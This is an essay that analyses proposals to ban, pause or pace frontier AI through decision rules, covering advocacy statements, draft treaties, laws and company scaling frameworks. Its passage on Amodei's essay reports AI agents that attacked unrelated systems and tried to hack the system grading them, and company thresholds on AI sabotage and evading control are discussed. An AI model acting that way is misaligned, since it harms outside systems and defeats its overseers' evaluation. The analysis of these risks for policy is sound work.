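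This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a pause on frontier AI would stop only one part of that progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their first result requires every technology that affects risk to speed up together. In one of their examples, technology creates danger while separate safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Humanity may survive indefinitely if the dangerous technology grows slowly enough, but a catastrophe becomes certain if that technology outpaces the safety measures by too much. People who want to slow AI while speeding up vaccines and disease detection can therefore accept the model and still support a pause.

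AI may also increase the other dangers before it reduces them. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI makes the necessary skills more widely available, and that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) raises the possibility that scientists have already made the discoveries needed for new biological catastrophes, and that only general technological progress, most likely in AI, is still needed to make them possible. It gives about even odds that faster science can reduce existential risk.

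The risk from a pause therefore depends on when it starts. Pausing before AI gives many people dangerous biological skills keeps the background risk down, while pausing later could leave those skills widespread without the defenses that stronger AI might provide. Governments could use existing AI to build some of those defenses during a pause, which would make a longer one less dangerous.

Worst-case rules handle other threats to human survival badly because they ignore how likely each danger is. Suppose the original table, with no rival, also includes a state in which a pandemic arrives that only advanced AI could have stopped. In that state, proceeding is worth +100, licensing −200 because the AI comes later, and a pause −1,000. Both maximin and minimax regret then select licensing, even if the pandemic is a thousand times less likely than a catastrophe caused by AI. A regulator who includes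 such a state should at least check whether comparing the yearly risks would change the choice.

### Lasting tyranny

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, because a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Both AI and the enforcement of a ban on it could lead to such a tyranny.

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A domestic regulator can approve or reject AI models without building any, but no neutral body has that role between countries. Governments might therefore merge frontier development into one international project, or let one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Governments might also need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself" to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. Attacks on forbidden data centers could start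 a war between great powers.

A company or government that gained control of superintelligence could use it to seize power. Unrestricted development carries this risk, but so does restraint, because an authoritarian state might seize power this way after democracies slowed down. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have sometimes been too quick to dismiss this risk of restraint. But restraint could also give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Governments that doubt AI would escape human control might still join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

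This possibility weakens maximin's support for a joint pause. In the table with joint options, the worst outcome of a joint pause is −50. If enforcement could end in lasting tyranny, the worst outcome is instead the value the regulator assigns to that tyranny. Joint licensing could need the same enforcement, so the best remaining alternative is domestic licensing, with a worst outcome of −700. Maximin still selects the joint pause if the regulator values tyranny at −600, but selects domestic licensing if the value is −800.

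People disagree about that value for good reasons. Most past tyrannies ended, and people living under one can still hope to change it, whereas extinction is final. AI could remove much of that hope by giving rulers surveillance and armies that do not depend on human cooperation. A treaty can lower the danger by dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work public and requiring governments to renew its powers regularly. But these safeguards also slow enforcement and make the agreement easier to leave, which increases the chance that a rival breaks out.

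## Which rule each proposal to ban, pause or pace AI relies on

People who propose limits on AI rarely name a decision rule. They usually describe a danger, ask for a limit and set a condition for lifting it, so readers have to infer the rule. The condition is often the best clue, because it shows how much doubt the proposer will accept.

### Bans that wait for evidence of safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories gave no probability of disaster. Their reasoning fits catastrophic precaution with the burden of proof on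 developers, and the short initial term also fits Sunstein's idea of giving something up now to keep an option open.

A pause has option value only if people learn something during it. Suppose a six-month pause loses 2.5 points in the standing example, half as much as a year-long one. At a 3 percent chance of danger, the pause is then worthwhile only if it has at least about an 8 percent chance of revealing whether AI is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers had no good use for the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

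The same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

Requiring consensus works much like worst-case expected value, in which the highest credible estimate of danger can decide the policy. If a regulator must wait until nearly all scientists agree, the most worried among them can keep the ban in place. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found nothing close to consensus. The statement does not specify how large a minority could prolong the ban, and a ban that one scientist in ten could prolong would be much stricter than one that took four in ten to prolong.

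Requiring public support before lifting the ban is different from requiring safety. If scientists knew that superintelligence was safe and voters still refused it, the ban would continue with no danger left to prevent, even though maximin, minimax regret and expected value would all favor lifting it. The requirement makes more sense as a right to refuse, a right that Häggström also defends.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, defended the statement in late 2025 in a podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He described something milder than the statement's wording suggests, an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Developers would submit evidence of a system's harms and benefits, and independent experts would decide whether the system was good for the public. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, observed that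 this amounts to licensing.

How cautious such an agency would be depends on its standard of proof. Tegmark mentions nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Suppose the agency required AI developers to show that the chance of danger was below 1 in 10,000. In the standing example, proceeding has the highest expected value until the chance of catastrophe reaches about 2.1 percent, so this standard would be about 200 times stricter. Maximizing expected value would justify it only if the catastrophe were valued at about −200,000 instead of −1,000. Some people would rate extinction that badly or worse. But no developer can currently show that the chance is close to 1 in 10,000, so the agency would in practice impose a pause.

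Tegmark also cites thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The FDA refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 victims were in other countries, but Tegmark wrongly describes over a hundred thousand American victims. The real history supports his argument better, because requiring evidence from the manufacturer spared the United States most of the harm.

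### Limits set low because nobody knows the danger point

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a ban in the form of a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid AI training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP), approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone.

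Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would forbid new models well short of the frontier. It would also ban keeping more than 16 advanced chips together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Researchers could not work on algorithms that bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would let developers get more out of the same computation. People could keep using existing AI.

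MIRI's team set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and because they expect that setting it too high would do enormous damage. Weighing the harm of a limit that is too high against the harm of one that is too low resembles minimax regret. The case for having a treaty at all fits catastrophic precaution better. The team considers even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and notes that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Maximin would ignore the treaty's drawbacks, but the team acknowledges that it gives up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current path creates more.

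A 10 percent chance of danger does not by itself favor a ban over licensing. In the running example, licensing is still the better choice at that probability unless inspectors miss more than 71 percent of dangerous models. MIRI's team seems to expect them to miss at least that share, since it argues that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. The team's case for a treaty therefore depends less on the 10 percent figure than on the belief that no licensing office could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

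The halt would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades. This is close to the open-ended commitment that Munthe warned about, and it gives a lot of discretion to whoever judges whether the problem is solved.

In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides AI development into what governments should prohibit and what they should manage. He would prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence, and wants the definitions to be as precise as possible. Powerful general systems short of that would need capable institutions to handle the gray areas. The prohibition fits catastrophic precaution, while management leaves room to weigh costs and benefits case by case.

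Aguirre would enforce limits mainly through AI chips, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Security features in the chips could reveal their location, cap how many work together and restrict how fast a model runs. They could also require the user to get new permission after a small amount of computation. Most laws let a developer carry on until the regulator acts, but under this permission system a slow or divided regulator would end up stopping everything instead of allowing it.

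Calls for a ban grew in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. One US senator wanted prison terms for developers, according to the headline *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years* (Tangermann, 2026). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This demand fits catastrophic precaution, since one of the main reasons for that rule is that proof of the danger may come too late. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that month, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their support for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions.

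### Whether near-certainty needs a worst-case rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold a more extreme view than the draft treaty requires. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge remotely like today's will cause human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that danger is nearly certain, and people who believe this don't need a worst-case rule to favor a pause. At a 95 percent chance of danger, the expected values in the standing example are −945 for proceeding, −53 for licensing and −9.5 for a pause. Maximin also selects the pause, but a regulator who follows it acts as if danger were certain without necessarily believing it.

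When the possible benefits are very large, the exact probability behind "nearly" matters. On Bostrom's figures, a launch with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone still gives people now alive an average of 70 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. At 99 percent, the average is only 14 years. Someone who cared only about people now alive, and could choose only between launching now and never launching, would therefore need to know which probability Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. The choice is easier if a halt can be temporary, because their claim is about current methods and a halt would give researchers time to find better ones.

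Their disagreement with critics is therefore about facts, especially how hard alignment is. The draft treaty quotes the book but also addresses governments that find it unconvincing. A government that accepts the book's claim can justify a halt by expected value alone. One that puts the danger at 10 percent needs either a stricter decision rule or good reason to think licensing would fail.

### Preparing to slow down

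In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Their request fits the irreversible harm principle, because building those tools takes resources now but keeps open the choice to slow down later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

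*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank Institute for Progress, makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations. It is a rare proposal that borrows the vocabulary of decision theory. One group of recommendations is supposed to "create option value" for international cooperation, for example by preparing ways to verify an agreement with China. In ordinary policy language, a low-regret measure is one that few people will be sorry to have taken, however things turn out. That is closer to robust decision making than to minimax regret, which can select a very expensive measure if every alternative risks a larger regret.

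Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, starting with international coordination. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives four tentative options for regulating American companies first. The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk ceiling, using only one of the two options in between.

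| Option | What it requires | Weakness that the group acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | For example, companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could generate training data in advance and use it later |
| Fixed shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI is at its most dangerous |
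| Older models for AI research | Companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | For example, less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessments are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes |

Companies would have to publish their safety research because it is hard to tell apart from capability research. A company that used its safety allocation to make models more capable would pay for the work and have to share the results with every competitor. The AI Futures Project would start the allocation at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

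Requiring AI researchers to use older models could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. If AI does little to speed up research, researchers lose little by using an older model. If AI speeds research up sharply, the restriction has a much larger effect. Suppose the danger in the standing example comes from rapid self-improvement, and the restriction is worth +95 if AI is safe and −60 if it is dangerous. The restriction then has a higher expected value than proceeding once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for ordinary licensing.

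### What the 1 percent ceiling means

The AI Futures Project based its ceiling of 1 percent on an estimate of how far the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China, not on a judgment about how much risk people should accept. The group calls the figure "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse.

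The ceiling also allows more total risk the longer it applies. For three companies at the ceiling, the total risk over 18 months is about 42 percent, close to the group's target of 40 percent. But pacing makes companies take longer to finish. If it adds a year, the total rises to about 59 percent, and keeping it at 40 percent requires an average of just under 0.6 percent a month per company.

Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. Averaging is closer to expected value than to a worst-case rule. For example, three equally weighted estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 percent average 0.9 percent, so the company could continue. Under worst-case expected value, the government would use the 2 percent estimate and stop the company.

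The group sets no fixed end date. It would tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. It is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI can fully automate coding, but its members disagree about starting sooner. Some think that would be clearly good in expectation, while others consider it neutral or slightly good. In August, their median forecasts for automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November, the titles on the AI Futures Project's feed included a forecast of an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves itself) in 2027 and another proposal to pace AI through computing power.

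### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September 2026 essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

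He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent such an agreement. He then wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

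He mainly argues that the extra time would now be useful. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the standing example, a year's delay loses 5 points, and each percentage point of danger removed adds 11 points to the expected value of proceeding afterward. The delay is worthwhile if it removes about half a percentage point of danger. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it favors delay for anyone who expects safety research to make even modest progress.

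Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. He argues that the people who build and govern AI can change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the idea that developing it is a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The standing example already allows for this, since the outcome in the dangerous state depends on the policy.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. His earlier estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly is consistent with this position in the standing example, where that probability makes licensing worth 45 and a pause −2.5. But if licensing were worth less than −250 in the dangerous state,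 the same probability would favor a pause.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes this confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who favors much more caution, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness makes the risks worse, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He and Amodei could therefore disagree about a pause while using the same decision rule.

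The proposed laws would apply to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they include mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as releases. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not improved in step with their capabilities.

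The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which could grow over time. Safety researchers can use the new model during the wait, so it could produce useful evidence. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and about a twentieth of the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested. A wait that ends on schedule also offers little protection if nobody has to act on what the researchers find. The capability thresholds are closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, because they tie further progress to evidence.

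### Permission by default and correction after harm

Opponents of advance limits often favor permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is strong evidence of serious harm. Ball defended something close to it on Shapira's podcast. He thinks companies should be able to develop and release new technology as long as they do not act with "reckless disregard or gross negligence", and that people who are harmed could sue.

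Ball considers catastrophic AI possible but unlikely, so part of his case is an expected-value argument that assigns catastrophe a low probability. He also expects a ban to do harm. A legal definition of superintelligence might cover a system that solved mathematical problems and sped up science without threatening anyone. Since researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, a ban would also need exemptions. He fears that these would create a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide cartel run by governments.

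Ball raises a separate problem for Tegmark's agency. Aviation regulators check specific claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking companies to prove that a plane will never crash. It is much less clear what a developer could certify about a system that can do almost anything. Ball also expects democratic politics to widen such an agency's powers. Industries threatened by useful AI might persuade it to reject models that eliminate jobs, so an agency meant to prevent extinction would end up protecting incumbents. That is a strong reason to limit the agency's mandate, but it does not show that ordinary liability would prevent a catastrophe.

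Liability works by making a company pay for the harm it causes. In the standing example, a developer who gained the full 100 from safe AI and had to pay for all 1,000 points of harm would proceed only if the chance of danger were below about 9 percent. If the company could pay only a hundredth of the damage before going bankrupt, it would proceed at any chance below about 91 percent. Ball imagines a pandemic that does $100 trillion in damage, which no company could pay for, and concedes that such extreme risks are a classic reason for public policy beyond lawsuits. For biological and cyber threats, he prefers measures further downstream to broad regulation of AI. He says nobody has given a persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

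He also doubts that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, but this assumes the company would notice that ability. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the problem arises when a developer sees mildly reassuring results and continues, even if the developer isn't reckless. Amodei concludes, more moderately, that companies need regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

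Some members of the Trump administration have also resisted calls for advance limits. In an interview reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents. Such a system could help with dangers that begin with small accidents, but not with a first accident that is irreversible.

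### Losing to China as a worst case

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September 2026, saying it would give China a competitive advantage (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He called the fears behind it a "sick conspiracy". Many warnings about China have the same form as the argument for a pause, although people often present them as the practical alternative to speculation about extinction. They describe one terrible outcome, do not estimate its probability, and rule out any policy that might allow it.

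Amodei similarly writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If he means that no chance of this is acceptable, he is applying a worst-case rule to a different state of the world. Anyone who applies such a rule to Chinese dominance but demands probabilities for extinction needs to explain the difference. They could reasonably answer that Chinese dominance is more likely, but that answer compares probabilities, so claims about both dangers must then meet the same standard of evidence.

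The argument for racing needs premises much like those for a pause. A Chinese lead would have to be disastrous and plausible, racing would have to prevent it, and no milder measure could be good enough. The last premise is again the easiest to attack. Amodei supports tighter chip controls as another way to hold China back. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing might give China stronger AI soon after the Americans build it. It suggests that pacing while improving security could lengthen the American lead.

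How much time the United States can spare is also uncertain, and a group could misjudge it even if it is right about the danger. MIRI's team thinks a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so it demands a global halt. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, so it supports domestic limits first.

### The proposals compared

Every entry in the table's last column is an inference, because none of these proposals formally adopts a decision rule. The trigger is whatever would justify the limit or bring it into effect.

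| Proposal | Trigger | Exit condition | Rule it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months, with new safety rules | Catastrophic precaution, with some option value |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence without agreement that it is safe | Scientific consensus and public support | Close to worst-case expected value, plus a right to refuse |
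| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | A plausible chance of extinction, even 10% | People can build superintelligence safely | Catastrophic precaution |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near-certain extinction with current methods | Much better methods and understanding | Expected value |
| Aguirre, 2025 | A runaway advance to superintelligence | For managed systems, permission that regulators keep renewing | Catastrophic precaution for the ban, case-by-case weighing for the rest |
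| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI that fully automates coding, or earlier | Limits change with the evidence and with China's pace | Expected value, while staying ahead of China |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | AI that speeds up its own development | A fixed wait, or matching gains in safety | Expected value and option value |
| Ball, late 2025 | Harm through recklessness or gross negligence | None needed, because there is no general advance limit | Expected value with a low chance of catastrophe |
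| Warnings about losing to China | Any slowdown that might let China lead | The rival no longer threatens to lead | Maximin, if the list of states leaves out loss of control at home |

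## Worst-case reasoning in laws, government action and company thresholds

Lawmakers and companies have already chosen some of the thresholds and remedies that catastrophic precaution requires for frontier AI. Most have chosen thresholds that are easy to meet and remedies that are mild. A developer who meets a threshold must test models, manage risks and publish reports, but can usually keep building.

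### Disclosure laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Developers must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

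The EU's AI Act does not forbid anyone to train a larger model. Its extra duties begin at a training run ten times the size of the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The act also defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which is close to expected value. In particular cases, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is a higher standard than plausibility.

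The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to catastrophic precaution. Its preamble recognizes the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria.

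California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

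Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Because developers must follow their own frameworks, the law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

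The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

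| Law | Training computation that triggers it | Harm it is concerned with | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no set number | Test, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
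| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a separate test for models distilled from larger ones | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, withhold unreasonably risky models |

These definitions of catastrophe cover far more than extinction. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold for a global catastrophe at five billion deaths, a hundred million times California's threshold of 50. A low threshold is reasonable for a law that mostly requires reporting, since regulators can learn from smaller disasters. It would be much harder to defend as a trigger for a pause, because many ordinary technologies could contribute to 50 deaths.

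These laws do not fit the worst-case rules, as the standing example shows. Suppose a disclosure law lowers the payoff by 1 point whatever happens and does not stop a dangerous model. Proceeding under the law is then worth +99 if AI is safe and −1,001 if it is dangerous, so maximin and minimax regret both rank it slightly below proceeding without the law. The law raises expected value if it improves safety practices enough to lower the chance of danger by more than about 0.09 percentage points. Worst-case rules would favor disclosure only if it led someone to stop a dangerous model in time, and these laws mostly leave that decision to the developer.

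### US federal action without a published rule

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. According to Fortune (2026), Trump rejected that draft to protect the American lead in AI. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, quotes him as saying it "could've been a blocker". Trump was therefore weighing benefits, especially staying ahead of China, before the framework existed.

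The order also states that it does not create a licensing system. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) regrets this in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order built a workable structure for regulation but did not make it mandatory.

Within two weeks the government used compulsion anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available version, Fable 5. The directive halted foreign use (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until July 1 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate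 AI.

The ban on foreign users was a much stronger measure than anything the disclosure laws require. It resembles catastrophic precaution in that the government did not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But it protects mainly against foreign misuse or theft. If the danger were that a model might escape human control, the nationality of its users would matter little.

OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks later. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, describes how the company agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell rival models. Trump had given the same reason for rejecting the earlier draft.

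Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner listed open questions, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments.

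Outsiders cannot check such a system against any decision rule because they do not know what harm triggers a delay, how plausible the harm must be, or whether officials weigh it against the benefits of release. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Without rulemaking, agencies also avoid the cost–benefit analysis that Circular A-4 asks of them.

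A formal licensing law would have to settle more of these questions. If American courts treated models or their outputs as protected speech, the law would probably need clear standards for refusal, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a judge. The government would also have to justify each refusal, which could be difficult when the reason is a danger whose probability nobody knows.

### Voluntary accords

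The White House accord of September 29 has no trigger. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised to maintain strong internal controls and to have an independent auditor check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would then review the findings. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

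The accord is best understood as ordinary risk management, with the benefits of rapid development taken for granted. An auditor under the accord can find that a company's controls are failing, but nothing requires the company to stop work on the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. The same day, he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Rugaber and colleagues also quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks the only ways to reduce the risks are legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

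The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement with broader aims, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

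"Always" suggests a worst-case rule, since it allows no trade-off between control and other benefits. To work as such a rule, the compact would need to specify what counts as losing control, how much evidence of that danger requires a government to act, and what the government must then do. The compact is still a proposal, and its disclosure and independent checks could leave every country free to continue.

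### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The large AI companies had written their own rules before these laws existed. Most are built around capability thresholds, abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

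Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to applying catastrophic precaution. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one needed. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. The company did not have to show that a catastrophe was likely, and the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

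Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive, whom Semafor quotes, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version was still current in early December, and it has four thresholds:

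- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- People rely heavily on an AI system that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely in a way that nobody can reverse.
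- A model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including those building AI.

The sabotage threshold is precautionary in form, because plausibility is enough to trigger it. Anthropic recommends that any developer who reaches it be required to make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. It firmly commits only to describing its models, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular reports.

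Those reports must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a cost–benefit judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

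If "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.8 percent. In the standing example, this is low enough to favor proceeding. If the catastrophe counts as −10,000 instead of −1,000, the same probability favors licensing. Maximin rejects proceeding in either case because a catastrophe remains possible.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

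| Company | What happens at a threshold | What changes if rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards and public risk reports, with a judgment of whether benefits justify the risk | Promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development as well at the "critical" level | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
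| Google DeepMind | A review of the case for safety before release | Adoption of its measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

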